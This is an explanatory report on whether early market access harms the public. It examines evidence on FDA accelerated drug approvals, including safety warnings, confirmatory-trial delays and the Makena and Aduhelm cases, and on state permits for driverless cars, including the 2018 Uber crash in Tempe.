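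Large fleets also have this problem. The Waymo crash reports in *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) cover eleven months and three software versions. If three versions shared 275 million death-free miles equally, the upper limit for each would be about 3.3 deaths per 100 million miles, three times the human rate. Waymo pools its releases for most comparisons because splitting the miles by release would weaken the statistics. Pooling is reasonable for judging the service's record to date, but pooled data are weaker evidence about the newest release. Developers can recover some of the lost evidence by replaying old recordings through the new software, if the replay is accurate and the sensors haven't changed.

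### A simple model of early access

Kalra and Paddock concluded that it may be impossible to establish the safety of driverless cars before the public uses them, even with better methods. They suggested pilot studies, along with rules that regulators revise as evidence comes in. A regulator who follows that advice has to accept some risk of admitting a bad product. The model below uses invented numbers to illustrate this trade-off and does not estimate the effect of any real exemption.

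| Symbol | Meaning | Value |
|---|---|---|
| N | People exposed each month | 1,000 |
| p | Chance that the product helps | 0.8 |
| b | Injuries prevented per person, if it helps | 0.01 |
| h | Extra injuries per person, if it harms | 0.02 |
| A | Months gained by early entry | 12 |
| D | Months a bad product stays in use | 12 or 36 |

Net gain = N × (p × b × A − (1 − p) × h × D)

The expected benefit of early entry is 1,000 × 0.8 × 0.01 × 12, or 96 injuries prevented. The expected harm is 1,000 × 0.2 × 0.02 × D, or four injuries for each of the D months that a bad product stays in use. If officials remove it after 12 months, the expected harm is 48 injuries, so early entry prevents a net 48. If they take 36 months, the expected harm is 144 injuries, a net increase of 48. Benefit and harm are equal at 24 months.

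The model assumes that ordinary testing would have caught every bad product and that officials never withdraw a good one by mistake. It holds the number of users constant, although a popular product may have far more by its third year. It also gives an injury to a pedestrian who never agreed to a trial the same weight as an injury to a patient who did.

Products can also improve with use, which the model leaves out. RAND's *Why Waiting for Perfect Autonomous Vehicles May Cost Lives* argues that driverless cars in widespread use would cover more miles, learn faster and become safer sooner. Kalra and Groves (2017), in *RAND Model of Automated Vehicle Safety (MAVS)*, built a fuller model in which small early risks may lead to larger gains later. Learning strengthens the case for early entry only if the company finds and fixes the product's faults, and it could do some of that in a smaller trial.

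The most misleading simplification is treating D as independent of h, because obvious harm should be quicker to detect. Suppose 10 in every 1,000 people would be injured each month without the product. A product that added 20 injuries a month would triple the count in its first month, and anyone keeping count would notice. If officials left it in use for 36 months, the likely reason would be that nobody was counting or nobody acted. A product that added one injury a month would be much harder to detect, because chance alone moves a count of 10 up or down by about three. The excess would take about 40 months to reach twice the normal variation, and by then the product would have injured about 40 people.

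## Do drugs approved on early evidence cause more harm?

Accelerated approval provides the longest record for checking such arithmetic. Drugs approved this way tend to receive more safety warnings afterwards than other drugs. It is still unknown whether they also injure a larger share of patients, because researchers have mostly counted warnings and withdrawals rather than injuries per patient treated.

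### How a surrogate endpoint shrinks the safety evidence

The FDA grants accelerated approval based on a surrogate endpoint and lets the company finish the confirmatory trial later. Since 1992, its regulations have also required a meaningful benefit over existing treatments, according to Keller and Heckman's *FDA's New Draft Accelerated Approval Guidance*. The early evidence comes from a pivotal trial, the main study the FDA uses to make its decision.

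Officially, the pathway relaxes only the proof of benefit. In guidance quoted in PharmTech's *FDA Releases Guidance on Accelerated Approvals*, the FDA wrote that these drugs "must meet the same statutory standards for safety and effectiveness" as other drugs. But a surrogate endpoint also lets a company run a smaller and shorter trial, as Wong, Mooghali and colleagues explain in *Use of Expedited Regulatory Programs and Clinical Development Times* (2023). A tumour can shrink within months, whereas a survival trial has to continue until enough patients have died to show a difference. The shorter trial also gives the company less time to find side effects.

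*Comparison of Duration of Postapproval vs Pivotal Trials for Therapeutic Agents* (Wallach, Ramachandran and colleagues, 2021) examined 32 uses of drugs that gained accelerated approval between 2009 and 2018. The median number of patients in the pivotal trials for each use was 164, and the median trial lasted 10 months. The confirmatory trials had a median of 520 patients.

A side effect that affects one patient in 100 has a 19% chance of not appearing in a trial of 164 patients, and about a 0.5% chance of not appearing in a trial of 520. A side effect that affects one in 1,000 would probably not appear in a trial of either size.

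Even when a side effect appears, it can be hard to recognise because these early trials often have no control group, as Naci, Shahzad and colleagues note in *Costs and benefits of early access to new cancer drugs* (2025). Tumours seldom shrink without treatment, so doctors can credit the drug when one does. But infections and heart attacks are common among seriously ill people anyway, and without a control group nobody can tell how many the drug caused.

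Ordinary approvals also leave gaps in safety evidence, and accelerated approval widens them. KFF Health News' *Nearly 1 In 3 Recent FDA Drug Approvals* cites earlier Yale research that found most pivotal trials, for drugs of all kinds, had fewer than 1,000 patients and lasted six months or less. *Longitudinal changes in the relative toxicity of FDA-approved oncology therapeutics* compares first and updated reports of the same randomised cancer trials. The first reports tended to understate how much more toxic the new drug was than its comparator, partly because some damage to the heart, lungs and hormone system takes time to appear.

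### More warnings after approval

After approving a drug, the FDA can issue a public safety communication or add a boxed warning, the most prominent safety notice on an American drug label. In the worst cases, the drug leaves the market. *Postmarket Safety Events Among Novel Therapeutics* (Downing, Shah and colleagues, 2017) counted these three kinds of event through February 2017 for all 222 new drugs that the FDA approved between 2001 and 2010. Seventy-one drugs had at least one event, typically about four years after approval.

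The researchers then compared drugs given accelerated approval with the rest, adjusting for characteristics such as the disease treated. Fricker reported for ecancer that safety events affected 60% of psychiatric drugs but only 21.4% of drugs for cancer and blood diseases. Most accelerated approvals are for cancer, so without this adjustment, the comparison could have made the pathway look safer than it was.

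The same year, Sana Mostaghim, Joshua Gagne and Aaron Kesselheim of Harvard Medical School looked for a match for each of 135 drugs from the FDA's expedited programs. A match was a drug of the same therapeutic class, approved outside those programs within three years of the expedited drug. They found matches for 96 and compared how often the safety sections of the labels changed in each group. The expedited programs were accelerated approval; priority review, which shortens the FDA's target for a decision from ten months to six; and fast track and breakthrough therapy, which give companies more help from the agency during development.

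Zhu and Liu (2022), in *Association of expedited review programmes with postmarketing safety events of new drugs*, studied a later group, the 338 new drugs approved between 2007 and 2017. They measured how soon each drug had its first safety event of any kind and its first serious one. Because 93% of the drugs had some event, usually a routine label change, the serious events are more informative.

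| Study | Comparison | Outcome | Ratio (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Downing and colleagues | Accelerated approval against other drugs | Withdrawals, boxed warnings and safety communications | 2.20 (1.15–4.21) |
| Mostaghim and colleagues | Any expedited program against none | All safety-related label changes | 1.38 (1.25–1.52) |
| Mostaghim and colleagues | Any expedited program against none | Changes to boxed warnings and contraindications | 1.48 (1.07–2.06) |
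| Zhu and Liu | Accelerated approval against other drugs | Time to first safety event | 1.33 (0.89–1.97) |
| Zhu and Liu | Accelerated approval against other drugs | Time to first serious safety event | 1.18 (0.55–2.51) |

A ratio above 1 means more events, or earlier ones, among the expedited drugs. Downing's estimate is a little over double, but the interval runs from 15% more events to more than four times as many. Zhu and Liu's result for serious events is compatible with anything from about half to two and a half times the risk, so it neither confirms nor contradicts Downing's finding. Their comparison group also included drugs from the other expedited programs, which may have made a real difference look smaller.

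Mostaghim's estimate is the most precise, but it can't isolate the effect of accelerated approval, since most of the expedited drugs had priority review. The absolute difference was also modest, at 0.94 label changes per drug per year for expedited drugs against 0.68 for the others, or about one extra change every four years. However, only three of the 67 changes to boxed warnings described a lower risk.

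FDA staff members Moureaud, Kidd and Jones reviewed this literature in *Expedited approval programs and potential impact on drug postmarketing safety-related actions*. They found five suitable studies, including Downing's and Mostaghim's, and all five linked expedited programs to more frequent, earlier or more significant safety actions. The studies covered overlapping periods and counted some of the same drugs, so their results are not fully independent. One study compared only cancer drugs and found that 7 of 23 with accelerated approval gained new warnings, compared with 1 of 32 with regular approval. Moureaud and colleagues concluded that the association justified closer monitoring but did not prove that the programs caused it.

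*The use of validated and nonvalidated surrogate endpoints* cites some contrary evidence from a European comparison of expedited and standard approvals from 1999 to 2009, which found no increase in safety alerts or withdrawals.

Rushed FDA reviews probably don't explain the American results. Downing found fewer than half as many safety events among drugs the agency reviewed in under 200 days, although these may have been the applications with the clearest evidence. Drugs approved close to the review deadline had 90% more events. Zhu and Liu likewise thought the programs that change how companies gather evidence mattered more than priority review, which only shortens the time officials spend reading it.

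### Missed risks or closer looking

Whether a drug gets a warning after approval depends on when somebody recognised the danger, so two equally dangerous drugs can have very different records. Suppose two drugs each damage the liver of one patient in 200. One maker tests its drug on 1,600 people, sees about eight cases and puts a warning on the label from the start. The other tests its drug on 160 people and has a 45% chance of seeing no cases. If it sees none and doctors discover the damage after approval, only the second drug gains a new warning.

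Before the warning, doctors who don't know about the risk won't check patients' livers. A smaller trial can therefore raise the harm rate even if the drug itself is no more toxic. How much the rate rises depends on how many people take the drug before the warning, and on whether doctors can prevent the damage once they know to look for it.

Shepshelovich and Amir (2018), in *Expedited approval of cancer drugs without randomized controlled trials*, describe evidence that cancer drugs approved without a randomised trial were more likely to need later label changes for common side effects, which a good trial should have measured. However, Pink Sheet's *Accelerated Approval, But Not Other Expedited Programs* summarises an analysis in which drugs with fewer patients in their safety data generally did not have more safety events after approval. The number of patients may matter less than whether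 the trial had a control group or how long it lasted.

More warnings may also mean that the drugs were monitored more closely. Doshi (2017), in *Speed vs safety in the FDA's new drug approvals*, was unconvinced by this explanation of Mostaghim's results, because priority review brings no extra monitoring after approval. That reasoning is good for priority review but weaker for accelerated approval, which requires the company to run another trial.

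*Postmarket Safety Actions for Novel Oncology Drugs Granted FDA's Accelerated Approval* (Mooghali, Wallach and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence for closer scrutiny. It covers all 52 new cancer drugs that first reached the market through accelerated approval between 2011 and 2020, and their safety actions up to April 2025. Thirty-six drugs had at least one, at a median of 2.2 years after approval. Most actions added warnings or precautions to the label. Six drugs gained a new boxed warning and two left the market for safety reasons.

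For 13 of the drugs, the FDA had required safety analyses as part of the studies that followed accelerated approval. Twelve of those 13 had a later safety action, compared with 24 of the other 39. This could be because required analyses uncover side effects that otherwise go unnoticed, or because the FDA asks for safety analyses when it already suspects a problem. The numbers are also small. The difference would not have been statistically significant if 11 of the 13 drugs, rather than 12, had had a later safety action.

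Another pattern in the same data suggests that warnings partly reflect how much a drug is used and how closely it is watched. Of the 33 drugs whose original use later won regular approval, 26 gained new warnings or precautions, compared with only 3 of the 11 whose original use was withdrawn. This is probably because the successful drugs had more patients and more years in which doctors could notice side effects, not because they were more dangerous.

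Mooghali and colleagues had no comparison group of cancer drugs with ordinary approval, so we can't conclude from their figure of 36 out of 52 that accelerated approval increased the number of safety actions. Doernberg, Wallach and colleagues (2026), in *Postmarket Drug Safety−Related Actions*, studied a much broader group of 560 drugs approved from 2001 to 2019. Among those approved after October 2013, drugs for which the FDA had ordered a safety study at approval took about a third as long to reach their first safety action as other drugs took. They did not list accelerated approval among the factors linked to the timing. Their result has the same ambiguity as Mooghali's, because the FDA doesn't choose at random which drugs to study.

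### Deaths and withdrawals

Withdrawals seem a firmer measure of harm than label changes, but they are rare. *Trends and Postmarketing Outcomes of Accelerated Approvals* (2026) reports that about 2% of all accelerated approvals from 1992 to 2025 were withdrawn over safety. *US Food and Drug Administration Accelerated Approval Program for Nononcology Drug Indications* reports no safety withdrawals among 57 uses outside cancer between 1992 and 2018, although the FDA often added boxed warnings.

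A dangerous drug may also stay on sale because patients have nothing better. *Postmarketing safety of orphan drugs* (Fan, Chan and colleagues, 2022) followed 214 drugs for rare diseases, about a quarter of which had accelerated approval. None left the market permanently for safety reasons. One of them, the leukaemia drug ponatinib, had accelerated approval and went off sale in 2013 because it could cause life-threatening blood clots. It returned two months later, after its benefits were judged to outweigh the risks for its small group of patients, so a count of permanent withdrawals would miss it.

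In Fan and colleagues' study, a boxed warning at approval and long-term use were the strongest predictors of severe safety actions. Accelerated approval was not a notable predictor once the researchers accounted for such factors. People with a fast-moving disease may not live long enough to suffer a side effect that develops slowly, so drugs for the sickest patients can look safer than they would be for anyone else.

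Individual cases can still be alarming. ICER's *Strengthening the FDA's Accelerated Approval Pathway* (2026) discusses Elevidys, a gene therapy for Duchenne muscular dystrophy, a muscle-wasting disease that mainly affects boys. The FDA approved it in 2023, and the deaths of several children after treatment raised questions about its safety and effectiveness. These deaths matter a great deal to a decision about Elevidys, but calculating a harm rate for the accelerated approval pathway would require the number of patients treated and an estimate of how many would have died without treatment.

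### What patients gained

Naci and colleagues came closest to weighing the two sides. They studied 90 cancer drug uses that gained accelerated approval between 2012 and 2020, and estimated how much longer patients lived because the drugs arrived early. They included only people on Medicare, the American public insurance program for those aged 65 and over.

They first estimated how many people had received each drug between its accelerated approval and either regular approval, withdrawal or the end of 2020. The total was 178,708. They then took survival figures from clinical trials and modelled how many patients would be alive each month with the new drug and with the older treatment. The model assumes a constant risk of death, so if median survival is m months, the share of patients still alive after t months is:

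S(t) = 0.5^(t/m)

Suppose median survival is 12 months on the older treatment and 18 months on the new drug. After a year, half the patients on the older treatment are alive, against 63% on the new drug. Among 1,000 patients, that is 130 more people alive in that month, or about 11 additional years of life. The researchers added up these monthly differences until the end of 2022.

The result was 76,164 life years gained, an average of about five months per patient. The average is misleading because three approvals produced 68.4% of the gain: nivolumab for melanoma, and pembrolizumab and pemetrexed for lung cancer. Only 45.3% of patients received a drug for a use that trials have shown to extend survival. In the model, 41 of the 90 uses brought no gain, and four uses shortened patients' lives.

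Several of the model's assumptions push the estimate up or down.

| Assumption | Likely effect on the estimated gain |
|---|---|
| Drugs without survival data gave no extra life | Too low, if some of them worked |
| Survival differences counted even when they could be due to chance | Too high |
| Where records could not separate similar uses of a drug, its patients counted towards a use with a survival benefit | Too high |
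| Counting stopped at the end of 2022 | Too low, because some patients lived on |
| Medicare patients did as well as people in trials | Too high, if older and frailer patients benefited less |
| Without early approval, patients would have waited until the actual date of regular approval | Too high, if companies would have finished their trials sooner |

Assuming a constant risk of death is a further simplification. If a minority of patients on a drug live for many years, a curve fitted to the median will miss much of their gain. An industry-sponsored study estimated a gain of 263,000 life years across the United States, but Naci and colleagues note that the study omitted 47% of the eligible uses and relied partly on non-randomised studies.

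Overall survival counts deaths from every cause, so the estimate already includes any fatal side effects that occurred in the trials. It leaves out non-fatal harm and any deaths that are more common among ordinary patients than among trial participants. That omission matters most for the 86,085 people who received drugs for uses with no survival benefit. They bore the side effects, and previous research suggests that few of them had a better quality of life.

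By a rough calculation, the missing harm would cancel out the 76,164 life years only if each of those 86,085 people lost the equivalent of almost 11 months of healthy life. That seems a lot for side effects alone, so early access to cancer drugs probably did more good than harm. Without the three most successful approvals, however, a loss of little more than three months each would be enough to cancel out the benefit.

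The gain also depends on how quickly the FDA sorts good drugs from bad ones. Among breast cancer drugs, uses with a survival benefit spent an average of 16.3 months under accelerated approval. Uses without one spent 36.4 months, so they had more than twice as long to reach patients on early evidence.

### Which measures fell

Accelerated approval openly lowered the evidence threshold for benefit, and in practice lowered it for safety too, because the trials became smaller and shorter. The legal duty changed mainly in timing. The standards for safety and effectiveness stayed the same on paper, but companies may now supply part of the proof after they start selling, with extra duties to study and report. Recourse did not obviously fall, since the pathway doesn't bar injured patients from suing and the FDA can withdraw these drugs through a faster procedure.

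Drugs approved on early evidence have not been shown to harm patients at a higher rate. To show this, researchers would have to follow patients with the same disease at the same stage and compare serious injuries per person treated between those on drugs with accelerated approval and those on drugs with ordinary approval. They would also have to look equally hard for injuries in both groups, which the existing studies of labels and withdrawals could not ensure.

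## Does the postponed proof for early-approved drugs arrive?

Most cancer drugs with accelerated approval eventually get a confirmatory trial that satisfies the FDA, usually after about three years. But many of those trials measure another surrogate endpoint, so the FDA can grant regular approval before anyone knows whether patients live longer. When a trial fails, the drug can stay on sale for years while its maker contests the result.

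### How accelerated approvals end

The FDA converts an accelerated approval by replacing it with a regular one. Tibau, Hwang and colleagues (2025), in *Factors in Time to Full Approval or Withdrawal for Anticancer Medicines*, traced all 166 cancer uses that gained accelerated approval between 1992 and 2022. Du, Zhang and Yang (2026), in *Comparison of the conditional approvals for anticancer drugs supported by single-arm trials*, looked only at cancer uses approved on the basis of trials in which every patient received the drug. The figures for other diseases come from *US Food and Drug Administration Accelerated Approval Program for Nononcology Drug Indications*.

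| Uses with accelerated approval | Status as of | Converted | Withdrawn | Still waiting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 166 for cancer, 1992–2022 | August 2024 | 102 (61%) | 30 | 34 |
| 161 for cancer, without a comparison group, 1992–2025 | August 2025 | 71 (44%) | 23 | 67 |
| 57 for other diseases, 1992–2018 | January 2022 | 43 (75%) | 4 | 10 |

The middle row has the most uses still waiting partly because it includes approvals only months old.

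In the first group, the median time was 3.1 years to conversion and 3.8 years to withdrawal. A quarter of the withdrawals took almost eight years or longer. These medians leave out the 34 undecided uses, some of which may take longer.

Drugs with greater benefits tended to convert to full approval sooner. The median time to conversion was 2.2 years when the confirmatory trial showed that patients lived longer, and 3.7 years when it did not. The pattern was similar for quality of life and for a European scale that weighs a cancer drug's benefits against its side effects. Two likely reasons are that a large benefit can show up in an early analysis and that companies have a strong incentive to report good results quickly. Tibau and colleagues could not separate these explanations, but they suggest that doctors should treat a long delay as a warning sign.

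Drugs that carried a boxed warning when they were approved early took 4.6 years to convert to full approval, compared with 2.9 years for the rest. Patients therefore tended to wait longer for proof of benefit from the drugs with the most serious known dangers.

Outside cancer, the median time to conversion was about four and a half years. Companies had not fulfilled the FDA's requirements for 17 of the 86 confirmatory trials, about one in five. Six of these trials were still running, four were late, and most of the others had stopped or no longer applied, so an unfulfilled requirement doesn't mean the drug failed. Nine trials, including some that fulfilled the requirements, failed to verify that the drug worked. These nine trials covered eight uses. The FDA later converted four of those uses, three because another trial had succeeded. Only one of the eight had lost its approval because of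 the failed trial, more than 11 years after the drug went on sale.

The higher conversion rate outside cancer partly reflects longer follow-up and better early evidence. Researchers randomised patients in 84 of the 93 trials behind the original non-cancer approvals, whereas most early cancer trials had no comparison group. HIV drugs made up 23 of the 57 uses, so the 75% rate may not hold for other diseases.

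### Why conversion is not proof of longer life

A company can get accelerated approval by showing that its drug shrinks tumours, then regular approval by showing that the drug delays their growth. The second result is better evidence because it usually comes from a larger trial with a comparison group. But delayed tumour growth is still a surrogate for what most patients want to know, which is whether the drug will help them live longer or feel better.

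*Assessing outcomes emerging after conversion to regular approval for cancer drug indications* (Tibau, Romano and colleagues, 2025) examined 77 confirmatory trials that had led to conversion to regular approval. Patients lived longer in 25 of the trials, and the other 52 relied on surrogate endpoints. After about five more years, evidence of longer survival had emerged for only seven more uses. Quality of life improved in nine trials at conversion, and evidence of an improvement appeared later in four others. Once a drug has regular approval, its maker has little to gain from paying for another trial and could be embarrassed by the result.

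*Clinical Benefit and Regulatory Outcomes of Cancer Drugs Receiving Accelerated Approval* (Liu, Kesselheim and Cliff, 2024) examined 46 cancer drug uses approved early between 2013 and 2017. After more than five years, 19 had improved neither survival nor quality of life in confirmatory trials, and seven had no results yet. According to McKnight's Senior Living, one of the 48 conversions to regular approval in the study came despite a negative confirmatory trial.

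A drug may extend life even if its trial showed no survival gain. The trial may have been too small, or patients in the comparison group may have switched to the new drug when their cancer worsened, which would hide its effect. Slower tumour growth can also be worthwhile if it spares patients pain. But only 35 of the 102 converted uses in the first study by Tibau and colleagues had quality-of-life results when they converted, and 14 of those showed an improvement. The 61% conversion rate therefore measures how often companies satisfied the FDA, and the share of drugs known to help patients live longer or better is considerably lower.

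### Makena: four years from failed trial to withdrawal

Makena was an injection for pregnant women who had previously had a premature baby. The FDA's *Briefing Materials Supporting CDER’s Proposal to Withdraw Approval of Makena* (2022) report that in the original trial of 463 women, 37% of those on the drug delivered before 37 weeks, compared with 55% of those on a placebo. The placebo figure was unusually high, as researchers would have expected about 37%. In 2006 the FDA's advisers voted 16 to 5 that delivery before 37 weeks was not an adequate surrogate for death and illness among newborns. After new data showed that babies born only a few weeks early also face higher risks, the FDA accepted this surrogate and approved Makena in February 2011.

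The company then had to show that the babies were healthier. It recruited mostly outside the United States, because few American women would risk getting a placebo once their doctors could prescribe the drug. The trial enrolled 1,708 women, and its results came out in 2019. The babies were no healthier, and the drug did not reduce premature births, the effect on which the FDA had based its approval.

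The FDA's drug centre proposed withdrawing Makena in October 2020. The company asked for a hearing, which did not take place until October 2022. Covis Pharma, which owned the drug by then, argued that the second trial had enrolled women at lower risk than the first. It wanted to keep selling Makena to a high-risk group while it ran another trial. The drug centre replied that neither trial had shown a benefit particular to high-risk women. It estimated that a new trial would take at least ten more years, leaving Makena on the market for 20 years without proof. It also thought that a placebo trial in the United States would be impossible while the drug remained approved. A patient representative on the advisory committee agreed that availability would matter, saying "I would find a way to get it" if the drug were on sale.

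The advisers voted 15 to 0 that the trial had not verified a benefit, and 14 to 1 against leaving Makena on the market (Witten, 2023, *Presiding Officer's Written Report Summarizing Public Hearing and Providing Recommendations*). In March 2023 Covis agreed to withdraw the drug but asked for time to use up existing stocks (BioPharma Dive). The FDA refused and ended the approval in April, two and a half years after first proposing to do so (Craven, 2023, *FDA withdraws pre-term birth drug Makena*). Doctors could still prescribe Makena for about four years after the failed trial, even though it had known risks, including blood clots, and no demonstrated benefit.

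### Aduhelm: withdrawal without an answer

Aduhelm, Biogen's drug for Alzheimer's disease, left the market faster, but the proof never arrived. The FDA's advisers rejected the evidence for it in November 2020. The FDA still granted accelerated approval in June 2021 because the drug reduced deposits of amyloid, a protein that builds up in patients' brains. Medicare offered only limited coverage, according to AJMC (2025).

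Biogen (2024) announced in January that it would stop selling Aduhelm and end the confirmatory trial. The company said it had weighed the time and money the trial would take against likely advances in the field, and that the decision had nothing to do with safety or effectiveness. It was already promoting Leqembi, a newer Alzheimer's drug with regular approval. Withdrawal protected future patients from an unproven drug, but those who had taken Aduhelm will probably never learn whether it helped them. A count of withdrawals combines cases like this one with those that follow a failed trial.

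The dispute over Aduhelm led the inspector general of the US health department to review the whole pathway. RAPS's *OIG raises concerns about accelerated approval* reports that in August 2021 the office cited scientific disputes inside the FDA and allegations that the agency had been too close to industry. The review, HHS OIG's *How FDA Used Its Accelerated Approval Pathway Raised Concerns* (January 2025), covered 24 drugs and raised concerns about three. Axios' *IG raises concern FDA accelerated approvals* (2025) lists them as Aduhelm, Makena and Exondys 51, a treatment for Duchenne muscular dystrophy. The FDA had approved all three despite objections from its own reviewers, its advisers or both. For two of them, the FDA had considered analyses that were not in the company's original plan, which makes it easier to mistake a chance result for a real one. The confirmatory trial for Exondys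 51 was running late.

The investigators chose ten of the 24 drugs after people they interviewed had raised concerns about them, so three out of 24 is not an estimate of how often the FDA makes such decisions. The HHS inspector general recommended that the FDA define when its internal council on accelerated approval must advise on an application. The FDA disagreed and had not carried out the recommendation when the inspector general closed it in May 2026. The FDA did adopt a second recommendation, to keep better records of its meetings with companies.

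### The 2022 reform

In December 2022 Congress gave the FDA power to require that a confirmatory trial be under way before approval, or within a set time afterwards. The FDA can also set enrolment targets, milestones and a completion date for the trial, as FDA Law Blog's *When is a confirmatory trial underway or conducted with due diligence* (2025) explains. If the company misses them, the FDA can treat this as a lack of diligence, which permits a fast withdrawal of the approval. Congress also changed the withdrawal procedure, but not for withdrawals already in progress, such as Makena's.

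Requiring the trial to start early addresses the recruitment problem that Makena's maker faced. It also lets the FDA use its strongest leverage, because the agency can withhold approval until the company has begun the trial. Once the drug is approved, the FDA has to threaten to take away a treatment that patients are already using.

The FDA's draft guidance *Accelerated Approval and Considerations for Determining Whether a Confirmatory Trial is Underway* (January 2025) sets three conditions for considering a trial under way. The trial must have a reasonable completion date, the company's progress and plans must make that date believable, and the first patients must have enrolled. Where the FDA requires a trial to be under way, it does not intend to approve the drug until the company meets these conditions. If it expects patients to drop out or not enrol once the drug is on sale, it may require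 full enrolment before approval. It may make exceptions for some rare diseases and for trials that have to wait for an event such as an outbreak. The FDA still listed the guidance as a draft in May 2026.

The agency began applying the principle before it published the definition. In March 2024 it turned down odronextamab, a cancer drug made by Regeneron, citing enrolment in the confirmatory trials, according to BioSpace's *When Are Confirmatory Trials ‘Underway’?*. A Regeneron executive complained that companies did not know what "well underway" meant. Such refusals make patients wait longer for any drug that turns out to work.

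There is some evidence that starting the confirmatory trial before approval shortens the wait. Among the converted cancer uses, those with a trial already running at approval took a median of 2.8 years to convert, compared with 5.6 years for the others. But companies that start early may also be better funded or have more promising drugs, so requiring the others to start early may not halve their wait.

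### Have the delays shortened?

Jenei, Hahn and colleagues (2025), in *Trends in time to withdrawal and full approval*, compared early-approved cancer uses from 1992–2013 with those from 2014–2024. The median time to full approval fell from 4.3 to 2.3 years, and the median time to withdrawal from 9.5 to 3.2 years. Most of the later period came before the 2022 reform, so the reform can explain little of the change.

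Figures like these can exaggerate the improvement. Suppose ten drugs gain accelerated approval on the same day and finish their trials after one year, two years and so on up to ten. The true median is five and a half years. A researcher who checks after four years will see only the four fastest drugs and calculate a median of two and a half. Beakes-Read, Neisser and colleagues caution in *Analysis of FDA's Accelerated Approval Program Performance December 1992–December 2021* (2022) that their median of 2.3 years for the latest decade will change as slower drugs convert. Liu and colleagues instead found that the median time to conversion had risen from 1.6 to 3.6 years, though they too found that withdrawals had become faster.

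The case that withdrawals have become faster is stronger than the case that conversions have. The FDA held a public meeting in April 2021 on six cancer uses that remained approved after disappointing trials, and companies withdrew four of them that year. A better test of speed would be the share of drugs from each approval year that had a final decision within five years, because it would also count undecided drugs. The first drugs approved after the reform will not reach the five-year mark until the end of 2027.

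### Deadlines and defaults

Beakes-Read and colleagues, who work for the drug company Amgen, defend the program as largely successful. They examined 30 accelerated approvals that had gone unconfirmed for longer than the usual 3.2 years and classed 22 as on time. Twelve of those were on time only because the company and the FDA had agreed to later milestones. The FDA's website did not routinely give the new dates, so an outsider could not tell how far the deadline had moved.

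Some of the reasons for delay were good. The pandemic disrupted three trials, and in four cancer trials patients' tumours were growing more slowly than the researchers had expected. An automatic withdrawal on the original date could have taken a useful drug from people who were doing well on it. A drug that fails its confirmatory trials can also still help some patients. The lung cancer drug Iressa left the US market after its confirmatory trials failed, but further research showed that it helped patients whose tumours had a particular mutation, and the FDA approved it again for them in 2015.

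A deadline still needs a consequence that takes effect if nobody acts. Under accelerated approval, the drug stays on sale by default. By law, the FDA "may" withdraw it, so officials have to decide to act, build a case and, if the company objects, defend that case while sales continue. A company with a failing drug therefore gains from delay even if it breaks no rule.

Approval could instead close to new patients by default on a fixed date, unless the company has supplied the proof or the regulator has published its reasons for an extension. Existing patients could continue treatment. The company would then have to justify any delay, and a good drug with a late trial could still get more time. Tibau and colleagues suggest a milder consequence, tying what insurers pay to the deadlines for confirmatory trials. Either approach would give a company that is already selling its product a financial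 reason to finish the study.

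## Do permits for driverless cars protect other road users?

Unlike patients offered a new drug, pedestrians and cyclists cannot choose which cars they share the road with. Waymo, the largest American robotaxi operator, has far fewer injury crashes per mile than human drivers, but it is less clear whether permits contributed much to that record. Permits have had their clearest effect after a crash, when officials could revoke them.

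### Permission to drive and permission to build

In the United States, states decide who may operate a vehicle on public roads, and the federal government sets standards for how vehicles are built. A company therefore needs whatever permission a state requires to test or run a driverless service there. It needs a federal exemption only if its vehicle lacks equipment that the federal standards require. Waymo adapts ordinary cars that still have steering wheels, so its current fleet needs no exemption. Zoox, whose cars have no steering wheel or pedals, needs both state permission and a federal exemption. Waymo's crash record is therefore evidence about driverless cars under state rules, but provides little evidence about vehicles exempt from federal design standards.

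California is the more demanding state. Its Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) requires companies to test with a safety driver in the car, then without one, before they can apply to run a commercial service. Rules that the state adopted in April 2026 require 50,000 miles at each testing stage for cars and 500,000 for heavy trucks, according to the DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026). Companies must also prepare a safety case, which is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that their hardware, software and operations are safe.

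Meeting the mileage requirement proves very little by itself. Human drivers in Waymo's cities have about four police-reported crashes per million miles on roads other than freeways, so an average driver would have roughly an 80% chance of covering the required 50,000 miles without one. A driver who crashed five times as often would still have more than a one-in-three chance. The requirement ensures a minimum amount of practice, but most of the evidence that a car is safe has to come from the safety case.

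California also regulates companies after it grants them a permit. They must answer calls from emergency crews within 30 seconds and clear their cars from an emergency zone within two minutes of an order. They must report miles travelled, system failures, hard braking and cars that get stuck. The DMV can limit a fleet's size, speed, location or operating weather without suspending the whole service. Since July 2026, police who see a driverless car break a traffic law have been able to issue a notice to its manufacturer, which must respond within 72 hours, according to the law firm Covington (2026).

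Arizona requires much less. A company can test with a human driver aboard without a special permit. To remove the driver, the company must give the state a plan for dealing with police and firefighters and a written statement that the car can obey traffic law and will come to a safe stop if its system fails. Arizona sets no minimum test mileage and doesn't require an official to approve a safety case before the cars start operating.

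### Uber in Tempe

In December 2016 Uber began carrying passengers in self-driving Volvos in San Francisco without a testing permit. It argued that the cars did not count as autonomous under California law because a person sat ready to take over. The DMV revoked the registrations of 16 cars, and Uber moved them to Arizona, whose governor publicly welcomed the company. Uber obtained a California permit a few months later but continued to test in Arizona.

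On the night of 18 March 2018, one of Uber's test cars killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), a federal agency that investigates accidents but can't make or enforce rules, reported in November 2019 that Uber's system had detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact. The system never identified her as a pedestrian, because its designers hadn't accounted for people crossing away from a crosswalk. While its system was driving, Uber also switched off the emergency braking that Volvo had built into the car. The safety driver was looking at her phone.

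The NTSB gave the driver's inattention as the probable cause of the crash. The contributing factors included Uber's inadequate assessment of safety risks, its poor supervision of drivers, and Arizona's insufficient oversight of testing. The state had no safety-focused process for approving tests, and the NTSB criticised it for not creating one after the crash. It recommended that Arizona require companies to submit a risk management plan, and that the state have experts evaluate it.

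California's permit might not have saved Herzberg. The state's rules at the time also allowed testing with one person behind the wheel. They required insurance, driver training and crash reports, but no official had to check whether the software could recognise someone crossing mid-block. California might have noticed that Uber supervised its drivers badly, but nothing in the permit guaranteed it. The NTSB's criticism supports a proper review of safety plans, which neither California nor Arizona required in 2018.

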